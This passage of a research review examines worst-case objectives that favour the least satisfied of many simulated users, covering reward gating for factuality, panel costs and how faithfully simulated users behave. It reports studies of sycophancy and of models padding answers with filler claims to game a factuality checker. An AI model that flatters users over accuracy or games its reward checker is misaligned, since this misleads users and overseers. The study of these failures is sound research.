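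On MATH500, accuracy was seven points higher for the worst persona with persona training than without it, and one point lower for the best. The other 15 personas averaged about 47.7% without the training and 47.5% with it, so almost all of the change was for the worst persona.

This is an easy case, because a mathematics problem has the same right answer whichever role the model plays. Preferences do conflict when a nurse and a schoolchild want different amounts of detail. The method still maximises average reward, as training with the persona pool does.

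Where groups do disagree, aiming at the minimum may not even produce the best minimum. *APPA* (2026) compared ways of combining rewards from demographic groups on survey questions. Training on the lowest group's reward gave consistently lower worst-group alignment than a method that adapts the groups' weights. One possible reason is that the minimum discards most of the training signal, as the standard CVaR gradient does. In that case the other users pay a price and the worst-off group gets less than it could have had. (Training on heavily masked messages had a similar result for shop customers.)

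### When the least satisfied user is wrong

A user may give an answer a low score because it contradicts a false belief they hold. Suppose the last of five users thinks antibiotics cure colds. A correct answer scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and a vague one that doesn't challenge the belief scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 5. The mean selects the correct answer, by 7.6 to 6.6, but the minimum and the mean of the two lowest scores both select the vague one. A worst-case objective is therefore more vulnerable than an average to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

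Real users do seem to mark down a model that holds its ground. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with the results. Separately, they asked each version questions from TruthfulQA and repeatedly challenged its answers:

| Instructions | Accuracy after challenges | Agreement with users' stated views |
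|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| None | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Agree and validate strongly | 8.7% | 89.5% |

The agreement figures come from a set of questions about language research, where 50% would be neutral. Participants rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. They also trusted the accurate version less, at 3.73 against 4.26. The strongly agreeable version didn't get significantly better ratings than the one without special instructions.

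The study measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so it doesn't show people choosing false answers over true ones. The instructions also changed the model's tone, and people may have disliked how the model disagreed more than the fact that it disagreed. *FIGS* (2026) supports that reading. A prompt that combined firmness about facts with proportionate warmth cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 24.9%, with no increase in failures to validate the user's feelings. A purely factual prompt reduced sycophancy further, by 5 to 18 points across four models, but failed to validate the user's feelings in 8.2% to 41.8% of cases. A developer could therefore include answers that are both warm and correct among the candidates.

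Training on approval is riskier. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that warmth's effects vary by task and method, but that reinforcement learning centred on empathy weakened factual recall. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces part of the problem to human feedback that mistakenly rewards agreement. Its remedy is to choose, from models no more sycophantic than the model was before training, the one closest in KL divergence to the usual training result.

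### Checking facts before combining scores

Whether antibiotics cure colds doesn't depend on who is asking, so the developer should check every candidate's accuracy separately, before using the users' scores. The developer then discards the candidates that fail and applies the worst-k-of-N rule to the rest. The vague answer in the example above would pass a check for false statements alone, so the developer must also check that the answer contains the fact the user needs.

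In training, the equivalent is a gate on the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one that uses F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well an answer matches a reference:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other rewards)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The other rewards are multiplied by 0 when F1 is 0 and by 0.73 when F1 is 1. If a worst-k-of-N value replaced those rewards, a completely wrong answer would earn no reward for pleasing the panel.

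The gate still lets a model trade some correctness for a higher panel value, although it is described as a barrier to this. If the panel's value runs from 0 to 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 and a panel value of 1 earns a reward of 0.81, slightly more than an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and a panel value of 0. A developer who wants a firm rule can set the panel's part of the reward to zero below a chosen level of accuracy.

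A weighted sum is even less strict, because enough credit for one quality can make up for a lack of another, including truth. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), for example, adds together the share of claims that a checker supports, a term for detail and a bonus for beating a reference answer.

Models can also learn to exploit the checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that every method that gives long answers put filler claims in about two fifths of them, and that one method's reward rose with the number of filler claims. A strict checker might also undermine a worst-case objective by rejecting simplified statements as false, which would remove the answers that suit a schoolchild best.

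### Ignoring irrelevant facts about the user

Telling the model about the user may not avoid the compromise, because earlier experiments showed that an irrelevant biography can make answers less accurate. *PersonaDual* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose, before answering, between a general mode that reasons from the question alone and a personalised mode that draws on the user's description.

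During training, the model writes equally many answers in each mode. The credit for an answer works out as its reward minus the other mode's average reward. If general answers average 0.8 and personalised ones 0.5, a correct general answer with a reward of 1 gets +0.5 and a correct personalised one gets +0.2, so the model learns to prefer the general mode for that question. Average accuracy on five sets of medical, general knowledge and mathematics questions was:

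| Model | Irrelevant user description | Relevant user description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46.0% | 53.1% |
| Trained only for objective reasoning | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| PersonaDual | 54.0% | 57.5% |

PersonaDual's accuracy was 54.7% with no description, so irrelevant details lowered it by only 0.7 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary training, since accuracy in the second row is only 1.3 points lower. The choice of mode mattered more for questions about personal preferences, where PersonaDual scored 77.3% and the model trained only for objective reasoning scored 68.9%. The gain from relevant descriptions may partly reflect hints, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after seeing the questions.

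### How many calls does a panel need?

The number of scoring calls per prompt is the number of candidates times users times repeats. With 16 candidates, 20 users and three repeats, one prompt needs 960 calls, compared with 16 for a single reward model. Each call may also take more computation, because a simulated user often writes out its reasoning.

Simulating conversations multiplies the number of model calls again. If every simulated user continues for four more exchanges before giving a score, each of the 960 evaluations requires nine calls (four user messages, four replies and a rating), for a total of 8,640.

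Training with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt and 20 users, takes at least 1.6 million scores, one from each user for each answer. That equals the scoring for about 1,700 prompts at 960 calls each, so a busy service would soon save as much scoring as the training used, leaving aside the computation needed to update the model.

Delay grows more slowly than the number of calls because a system can collect scores in parallel, but it still has to wait for the slowest call. If 1% of calls take more than ten seconds, the chance of a delay that long is 15% with 16 calls and over 99.9% with 960. Dropping late scores usually changes a mean little, but it can raise a minimum because the missing score could be the lowest. Parallel calls also can't shorten a single conversation, because its turns must happen in order.

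### Dropping weak candidates early

Successive halving saves calls by screening candidates in stages. *AdaEva* (2026) describes using a partial evaluation to remove a fixed fraction of the candidates, then evaluating the rest more fully. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) applies this method to programs that control AI agents, keeping 30 candidates, then 15, 8 and finally 1 as the number of test items rises from 30 to 300.

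For a panel, the stages could look like this:

1. Five users score all 16 candidates once (80 calls), and the best eight remain.
2. The other 15 users score those eight once (120 calls), and the best four remain.
3. All 20 users score the last four twice more (160 calls).

The total is 360 calls instead of 960. However, if only one of the 20 users is badly served and the first five are drawn at random, that user has a 75% chance of being left out of the first stage. The first stage would then favour answers like A and might discard B. Putting the users who gave the lowest scores on earlier prompts into the first stage would reduce this risk.

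Low scores also allow a safer shortcut. Once k users have scored an answer, further scores can only lower the mean of its k lowest scores or leave it unchanged. The developer can therefore drop a candidate as soon as this mean falls below another candidate's final one. In the five-user table with k = 1, suppose all five users score B first and its minimum is 6. User 5 then gives A a 2, C a 5 and D a 3, which rules out all three. In this ideal order, the developer needs eight scores instead of 20. Noisy scores would require a safety margin.

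Repeated judge calls can also be divided unevenly among answers. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) direct more calls to the answers whose scores vary most, which reduced the largest estimation errors for the same total number of calls. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), the task was to count the answers that a judge would very probably give top marks. Adaptive repeats matched the accuracy of an even allocation with 81% to 88% fewer calls, which were simulated by drawing from each judge's known score distribution. With a different statistical model, the adaptive method's 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of runs.

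### Can one scorer replace the panel?

A developer can also train one model to reproduce the panel's judgement. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a group of large models judge two answers separately, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. They then trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out the whole discussion. On RewardBench, a test of judges, accuracy fell from 94.5% with the group to 91.3% with the single model. The time for 100 judgements fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.5, and total model size fell from 260 billion parameters to 14 billion.

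The judges on that panel look for one correct verdict, and the training data include only discussions that reached it. A panel of users has no such verdict, and a worst-case objective needs its disagreements. Training a scorer on averages also loses these disagreements. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) has varied personas rate answers from 0 to 10 and uses their mean as the label, so a model trained on these labels couldn't distinguish answer B from any other answer with a mean of 6.

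A better scorer would predict each user's score. Freedman's method learns a small set of shared reward functions and weights for how much each annotator cares about each one. Suppose one function gives an answer 9 for detail and another gives it 2 for simplicity. A nurse with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores the answer 8.3, and a schoolchild with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 scores it 3.4. Scoring 16 candidates takes 16 model evaluations for any number of users, because each user's score is a weighted sum of the same function outputs. The method needs preference data from every annotator, and it can't represent a need that none of the shared functions measures.

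### Showing more than one answer

The trade-off in the five-user table disappears if the system shows both A and B and each user reads the one they prefer. The scores become 9, 9, 9, 9 and 6, with a minimum of 6 and a mean of 8.4, which is higher than the mean of any single answer in the table.

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a model that shows m answers and lets a random user pick their favourite. They prove that, with suitable training, the user will like that favourite at least as much as a single answer from any rival model with probability at least m/(m + 1), and that no method can guarantee more. The guaranteed probability is 1/2 for one answer, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

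The number comes from a symmetry argument. If a model draws m + 1 answers in the same way, the last one is the user's clear favourite with probability at most 1/(m + 1). Cai and Zheng turn this into a game in which m + 1 copies of the model each try to write the user's favourite answer. At an equilibrium where all the copies behave alike, no rival can beat the other m copies with probability above 1/(m + 1).

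Generating several answers can be no better than generating one if the model was trained in the ordinary way, to win single comparisons. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, such a model always writes the first, so 49% of users don't get the answer they want even when they are shown ten.

The guarantee concerns a random user and may do little for a small group. The model must sometimes write each answer that is the favourite of more than 1/(m + 1) of users, so an answer that 5% of users like best has this protection only when m is at least 20, and few people would read 20 answers. Users must also recognise which answer suits them, and someone who can't follow a medical explanation may not know which of three to trust. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on how people choose.

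### Asking the user first

A system can also ask a few questions before it answers. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sensitive questions about health, money, relationships and other subjects. Its method, RAISE, can ask the user about any of ten attributes, including age, job, emotional state and history of self-harm. After each of the user's replies, the model judges whether it has enough information to respond safely. A planner suggests what to ask next, based on the order of questions that worked best for similar requests in an earlier search.

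GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation, and the safety score is the average of the three ratings. Averaged across six models, the safety score rose from 2.86 without questions to 3.56 when the model could ask questions, and to 3.77 with the planner. RAISE asked an average of 2.7 questions per user. The gain varied widely between models. DeepSeek 7B's score rose from 2.64 to 3.07, and QwQ-32B's rose from 3.13 to 4.55.

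The gain depends heavily on what the system asks. In a separate test with one known attribute at a time, knowing the user's mental health raised the score from 3.12 to 3.97, but knowing their gender raised it only to 3.33. Part of any gain is built into the measure, because an answer can hardly fit a situation the model knows nothing about. However, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with human ratings in a check of 350 cases (a correlation of 0.92). The results are averages, so they don't show whether the most vulnerable users gained most. They also don't measure factual accuracy.

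Questions take up the user's time and require personal information that some people won't want to give. They can also reduce the computation a panel needs. If the replies rule out 15 of 20 personas, three rounds of scoring for 16 candidates take 240 calls instead of 960. But if the system rules out the wrong personas, the user loses the full panel's protection.

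## Do simulated users show who is really served worst?

One wrong persona can change which answer a worst-case objective selects, but it has less effect on an average. Suppose the simulating model gives answer C a 4 for user 2 in the five-user table, when the real person would give it an 8. C's mean falls from 7.4 to 6.6, and A still has the highest mean. But the mean of C's two lowest scores falls from 6.5 to 4.5, so B replaces C as the winner under that rule. Four people lose two points each from the switch to B, largely because of a complaint that no real user has. Training could make this worse by repeatedly adjusting the model to please the imagined user.

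Repeated scoring doesn't fix a consistent error like this one. Suppose 19 people would give an answer a 7 and one would give it a 5, and each persona's score is off by a fixed amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The panel's mean is typically off by only about 0.2 points, but the person who is really served worst has the lowest simulated score only about 56% of the time.

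An error in the other direction is harder to notice. If simulated user 5 gives A a 9 instead of a 2, A wins by both the mean and the minimum, and there is no low score to investigate.

A panel of simulated users may misidentify the people served worst because it has no persona for them, because its simulated users don't behave like real people, or because they behave convincingly but still judge answers wrongly.

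### People the panel leaves out

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well one generic simulated customer represents different groups of people. They took shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and removed identity and personality cues from the instructions. GPT-4o (2024) was both the agent and the simulated customer. They also recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect or country, and each person attempted four of 18 tasks.

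The calibration error below is the average gap, over six levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rate with real people and with the simulated customer:

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **US, all ages** | | |
| Standard American English | 11.7 | 50.6% |
| African American Vernacular English | 20.3 | 39.4% |
| **Ages 18 to 34** | | |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
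| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

A simulated customer with no identity gives one success rate for everyone, so a developer who relied on it would not see the 11-point gap between the two American dialects. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part.

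The evidence about countries is weaker. The differences in success weren't statistically significant, and each country's calibration error is based on roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance alone would produce an error of about 7 points. The researchers also sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, which probably adds to every group's error, because a task that failed all five might succeed on a sixth.

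*PrivacySIM* (2026) found a similar problem with privacy decisions. Without persona details, models defaulted to an average user's behaviour and did poorly on people who were more restrictive. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Chen which found that simulated customers can also understate real differences between groups.

### Simulated users who don't behave like people

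Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulated customer's place on 165 τ-bench tasks, then compared 31 simulators with them. Their User-Sim Index (USI) runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, how users give out information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Each is an average of several measures. To score a measure, the researchers take the human and simulated values, divide twice the smaller one by the sum of both, and multiply by 100. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. ECE is a calibration error like the one above, written as a fraction. Eval is 100 minus the average gap, as a percentage of the rating scale, between simulated and human ratings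 of the same conversations.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, the mean of six scores. Comparing separate groups of real people with each other gave an index of 92.7. Simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less than real ones. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real people and up to 77.8% of simulated ones, so a panel of such simulated users would make most users look better served than they are.

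A high index doesn't show that a simulator can identify the worst-served users. D1 to D4 compare whole populations, so a simulator could produce the right amount of angry language but assign it to the wrong customers. Eval is a more relevant measure for a panel. Among the 16 simulators in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest Eval score, 78.3, but an index of only 61.8. A developer who picks the simulator with the highest index may therefore not get the best judge.

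The success rate isn't a safe substitute for ratings either. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variety in real users' behaviour appears in simulators' behaviour. The researchers took users' goals from 5,000 real WildChat conversations on coding and writing, and had 24 simulators pursue them. A language model then described how each user made requests, gave context and responded, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

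The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were spread across the clusters. A value of 0 means the two distributions are identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.246. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b, at 0.411, though its true divergence may be higher because its training data overlapped with the test.

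Mehri and colleagues also separate behaviour that simulators miss, which can hide badly served people, from behaviour that they invent, which can create complaints that no real user has. A mixture of simulators with complementary behaviour was closer to real users than either simulator alone, which is a reason to build a panel from more than one model.

### Why do simulated users act like assistants?

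Developers train most language models to be helpful, and a prompt to play a user doesn't fully override that training. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this assistant bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 conversations twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations to get a "user role vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations as it writes pushes it towards acting like a user.

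The vector made requests shorter and more casual. It also made the model more likely to abandon a conversation, but on 735 real conversations, the model identified the turn at which the person left in at most 5.9% of cases.

Stronger steering also made simulated users less individual. In maths tutoring, doubt appeared in 33.7% of real students' messages, 39.4% of the unsteered model's and 57.2% of the most strongly steered model's. When the prompt included a profile of a particular student's writing style, strong steering lowered similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. This is a problem for a worst-case panel, which depends on differences between users.

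### Believable users who judge wrongly

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of people's judgements with simulated ones. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The models were a standard Llama model, one prompted with information about the person, one fine-tuned on everyone's earlier preferences, and one fine-tuned to adapt to each person.

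GPT-4o then played a "twin" of each person, using their demographics, values and stated wishes for AI behaviour. In one version the twin read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other it held its own conversations first. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones:

| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
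|---|---|---|
| The person's own numerical ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random choice | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.11 means that the twin and the person ranked about 56% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yet the twins recovered the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, though across only four models.

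Position bias shows how both results can be true. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the model listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2%. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias largely cancelled out over 1,855 comparisons, but it could still distort any single person's ranking. A developer can reduce the bias by having simulated users score each answer separately.

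PRISM-X compares how each person ranks four models. These rankings don't show which people are least satisfied with a given model, because someone who dislikes all four still has to put one first. The study also simulated users with a 2024 model and a simple persona prompt, so newer simulators may do better.

Predicting dissatisfaction seems to be hard. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judge models could tell which parts of personalised research reports users disliked. The judges received six examples and information about each user, such as their papers, but did no better than always guessing the more common response.

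### When the answer changes the persona

A persona leaves most of a person's life unspecified, and the simulating model fills the gaps using everything in its context, including the answer it is supposed to judge. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call the result user drift. In their example, a health coach that discusses exercise in technical terms may lead the model to simulate "a 30-year-old man" as a serious athlete, while a coach that speaks generally may lead it to simulate him as less active.

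Researchers tested for drift by showing identical personas different material, such as a conversation praising a book or one criticising it. They then asked about facts the material couldn't change, including the person's race, citizenship and political party. The distribution of answers differed between conditions for most of the models tested. Small differences could arise by chance, because each persona had at most 30 runs per condition.

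If a simulated user drifts to suit each answer, the simulation could hide the users whom a worst-case objective is meant to find. A simulated schoolchild given a technical explanation of insulin might become a keen young scientist who enjoys it, but the same schoolchild might become a grateful beginner when given a simple one. Both answers could then score well, because each would be rated by a reader it suits.

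Adding details related to the question to a persona reduced drift for many models, but adding general ones such as region and income sometimes increased it. The schoolchild's persona should therefore state which biological terms the child knows, and adding a postcode probably won't help.

Telling a persona that it doesn't know something may not stop the underlying model's knowledge from affecting its ratings. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), instructions told personas that they had never heard of certain real items, such as psyllium husk. When asked, the personas denied knowing them in all 96 questions. To test whether the model's knowledge still affected their ratings, the paper compares ratings of each real item with those of an invented item that has a similar name. A systematic difference is evidence that it did. Similarly, a simulated schoolchild could find an explanation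 clear because the underlying model already understands insulin.

### Do better simulators solve the problem?

One response is to train a model on what people write instead of asking an assistant to imitate them. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train UserLM-8b to write the human side from a short summary of what the person wanted. A detector of AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's opening messages an average 80% probability of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and at most about 3% for prompted assistants. Larger or more capable assistants weren't consistently better at playing users.

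When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user on 65 maths and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no real users attempted those tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found that agents succeeded less often with UserLM-8b, and attribute this to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index.

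A successor, UserLM-2.0, improves on this weakness. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), its conversations covered 90% of the user's subgoals, up from 68% for UserLM-8b, and 4.3% of its turns were empty, compared with 6.9% for people. This makes it a better simulator of users in general. UserLM-8b was built to represent a broad audience, and Naous and colleagues leave simulating specific groups, such as non-native English speakers in the Middle East, to future work.

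*HumanLM* (2026) instead trains a simulator to state a particular user's beliefs and emotions as well as the response. In a study with 111 participants, its responses were the most similar to those of real users. A version called humanlm-opinion came within 0.001 of the best simulator on coding in Mehri and colleagues' comparison. But its User-Sim Index was 46.9, the lowest of the 16, so a simulator that does well on one measure of realism can do badly on another.

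Better persona descriptions can make simulated users more distinct. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, replaced labels such as "anxious" with target rates for hedging, politeness, questions and other features of language. For most of the models they tested, this made eight customer types easier to tell apart and closer to their specifications. The effect was small for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers caution that a persona can match its specified style without sounding natural. Matching the style also doesn't make the persona's judgements accurate.

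Standard checks can miss serious faults in a simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten kinds of failure, including simulated users who approve broken work. Three existing sets of metrics detected five or six of the ten, and a set adapted from the User-Sim Index paper detected none. The researchers' own metrics, designed around such failures, detected all ten.

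A profile drawn from a conversation with a bad agent can record the person's justified annoyance as a permanent trait. The simulated user then stays critical even when a new agent does everything right, and worst-case optimisation would keep adjusting the model to please this user. TIPER and Persona Policies, which search for difficult or varied personas, therefore also need evidence that the personas they find match real people.

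Disagreement between simulating models gives some warning that their estimates are wrong. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, compared six models' predictions with real survey answers to 60 questions in 12 countries. Disagreement distinguished invalid estimates from valid ones better for differences between two groups (AUC 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than for one group's answers (0.71). An error that affects both groups equally cancels when the developer compares them, which is encouraging for finding the worst-served group. But disagreement won't reveal an error about one group if all six models make it.

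### Do the lowest simulated scores belong to the right people?

A developer can test this directly by having real people and their simulated counterparts score the same answers, then comparing who is at the bottom. None of the studies above reports such a test. With 200 people chosen at random and the lowest 10% as the target, it could work like this:

1. Collect each person's background and needs, and write the personas before anyone sees the answers.
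2. Have each person rate the same answers twice, some days apart.
3. Have each simulated counterpart score those answers.
4. For each answer, count how many of the 20 people with the lowest simulated scores are also among the 20 with the lowest real scores.

Random selection would match two of the 20 on average. The overlap between people's first and second ratings gives a realistic upper target, since people aren't perfectly consistent. One answer isn't enough for a reliable result, because if the true match rate is 40%, the estimate from 20 people has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

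The size of the mistakes matters too, because confusing a person who gives a 3 with one who gives a 3.5 does little harm. Suppose the average real score is 7, the 20 least satisfied people average 3, and the 20 people the panel predicts will be least satisfied actually average 6. The predicted group's shortfall is then only a quarter of the true one, since (7 − 6)/(7 − 3) = 1/4. The developer should identify the least satisfied people from their first ratings and calculate all three averages from their second ratings, so that a few unusually harsh first ratings don't exaggerate the shortfall.

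Ratings alone can mislead, because some real people give everything low ratings and others dislike a correct answer. For an explanation of insulin, the developer could also ask each person a few questions to check whether they understood it.

After a broad test like this, developers can run smaller checks with people from the groups that the panel scores lowest. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a similar approach for comparing agents, in which simulators run the broad comparison and people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. But if developers recruit only from the lowest-scoring groups, they can find false complaints but will miss people whom the panel wrongly scores as satisfied. Each check therefore needs some people from the rest of the population, including people who match none of the personas.
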